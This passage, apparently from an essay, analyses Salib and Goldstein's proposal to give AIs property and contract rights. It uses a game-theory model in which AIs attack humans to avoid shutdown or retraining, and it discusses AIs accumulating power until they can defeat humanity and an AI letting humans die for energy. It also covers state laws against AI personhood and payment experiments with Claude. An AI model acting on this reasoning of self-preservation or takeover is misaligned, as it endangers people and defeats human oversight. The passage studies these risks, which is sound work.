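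They begin with what they expect to happen without such rights. A developer that owns an AI can switch it off or retrain it, and will want to do so if another version would serve its purposes better. An AI with goals of its own would therefore have a reason to attack first, and humans who understood this would have a reason to attack before it did. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players in a game with these payoffs:

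| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking a hostile one yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein chose the figures for illustration, and the result depends on their order, not their exact size.

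A right not to be switched off might not solve the problem. In one version of Salib and Goldstein's game, humans exploit the AIs but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 by obeying, more than they would get from a war, and humans get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works. The AIs need at least 1,000 to make obeying as good as war, which leaves humans at most 2,999. Humans would do better by leaving the AIs alone, and the AIs would then attack. Salib and Goldstein also think AIs would doubt that humans would keep honouring rights that cost them money.

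Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading unless one attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking a peaceful partner.

This calculation gives future exchanges the same weight as present ones. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That holds only if the discounting is very slight. Suppose trade has a fixed chance x of ending for good after each exchange. The expected value of trading is then 3/x, which is greater than 5,000 only if x is below 0.06%. If x is 0.1%, trade is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better.

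Even when trade is worth more than conflict, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs rights before the AIs become dangerous, so that humans show their peaceful intentions first.

#### Trade instead of savings

These payoffs don't include the AIs' savings. An AI that spends its earnings at once has as much reason to keep the peace as one that saves them all, because either would lose the next exchange if it attacked. AIs need property rights in this scheme so that nobody can take what they earn from their contracts. The scheme could therefore work with AIs that earn only a subsistence wage, as long as humans have something to sell them.

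Human rentiers in Hanson's scenario may have nothing to offer AIs. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing to offer, private law rights "will generate no human safety". AIs might buy land and other resources from humans for a while, but this trade would restrain them only until humans had sold what the AIs wanted. Rent is a similarly weak restraint, because an AI that seized the land could use it without paying.

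Salib and Goldstein hope that human work will stay valuable even when AIs are better at everything. They compare an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. For the same reason, an AI short of computer chips might hire humans to maintain its servers. But an AI short of energy, which humans also need, might prefer to take the energy and let the humans die.

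Their argument gives AIs without savings a reason to spare humans who work. Hanson and Assadi's argument gives a reason to spare humans who don't work, but it applies to AIs that have savings. Neither argument gives AIs without savings much reason to spare humans who don't work.

#### When rights make AIs more dangerous

Salib and Goldstein also identify a case in which giving an AI rights would raise the risk. In this case, humans can't reliably control a moderately powerful AI, but the AI would take a real risk by attacking them. The AI uses its rights to gain money and power until it can defeat humans with little loss to itself and no longer benefits from trading with them. Rights would have postponed the conflict, but humans would have no hope of winning it. If the AI had not had rights, humans might have won an earlier war and learned not to build such AIs again.

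Savings may not make AIs more peaceful, because a richer AI has more to lose but can also buy more protection. If an AI becomes ten times richer and uses the money to cut its risk of losing everything from 10% to 1%, its expected loss from a seizure stays the same.

To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs a right to copy themselves freely, but they don't discuss how this could affect saving. In Hanson's scenario, unlimited copying pushes wages down to subsistence, so a strict limit could leave each AI with more to save.

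### The law in 2026

Salib and Goldstein report that under current law an AI, however capable, has no rights or duties and belongs to whoever made it. An AI can manage a bank account, but the money belongs to someone else. They write mainly about the United States, though there is no well-known case of another country letting an AI hold title in its own name.

Several American states have passed laws to keep it that way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds Tennessee, but in June 2026 The Regulatory Review still described Tennessee's bill as pending. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and legislators had introduced others in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington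 and Missouri.

The legislators were worried about more than AI. Liebman (2026) recounts in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the sponsor of Idaho's law warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise AI, plants, bodies of water or the weather as legal persons.

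Utah's ban seems to cover the kind of rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. The bill's text in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", which would normally mean a body such as a corporation. It also defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens. If ems ever existed, a court would have to decide whether a software copy of a person met that definition.

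Ohio's bill would bar AIs from owning or controlling property of any kind, including bank accounts and digital assets, according to the text quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*, an online commentary. Anything an AI produced would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the AI. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood* reports that Missouri's bill would also stop AIs from owning property.

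Claggett, a supporter of the Ohio bill, told News From The States that courts must be able to blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". That worry is sensible for present-day AI, but a law like this would also prevent AIs from acquiring the property that is supposed to give them an interest in protecting everyone else's.

### Offering a model money

Developers can still offer an AI money if a human holds it for the AI. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, promised money to a version of Claude if it revealed that it objected to its training.

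Researchers can test whether a promise of payment changes what a model does by making the same request with and without the promise. The comparison gives much weaker evidence that the model wants to own anything. The model learned from human writing, in which people usually like being paid, and it may respond as a person would. The money might also persuade it that the request is serious. If it asks the researchers to give the money to charity, it may care about what the charity does without wanting property of its own.

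A refusal would also be hard to interpret. The developer keeps legal title to the money, as a Roman master did with a slave's peculium, and the AI can't sue if the developer breaks its promise. Even an AI that strongly wanted money might turn down the offer because it didn't trust the developer to pay.

A better test of saving would give a model an account that lasted through many separate tasks and grew if the model left it alone. Researchers could see whether the model delayed spending and whether it gave up anything to protect the account. They could also compare real money with pretend money, as Margalit and Shayo did with human investors. Researchers would have to give the model a chance to take from somebody else's account to test whether it respected other owners, as the experiments in Benin did with villagers.

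Even a clear result would apply only to the model tested, because its developer could train the next version to save nothing or to hand back every payment.
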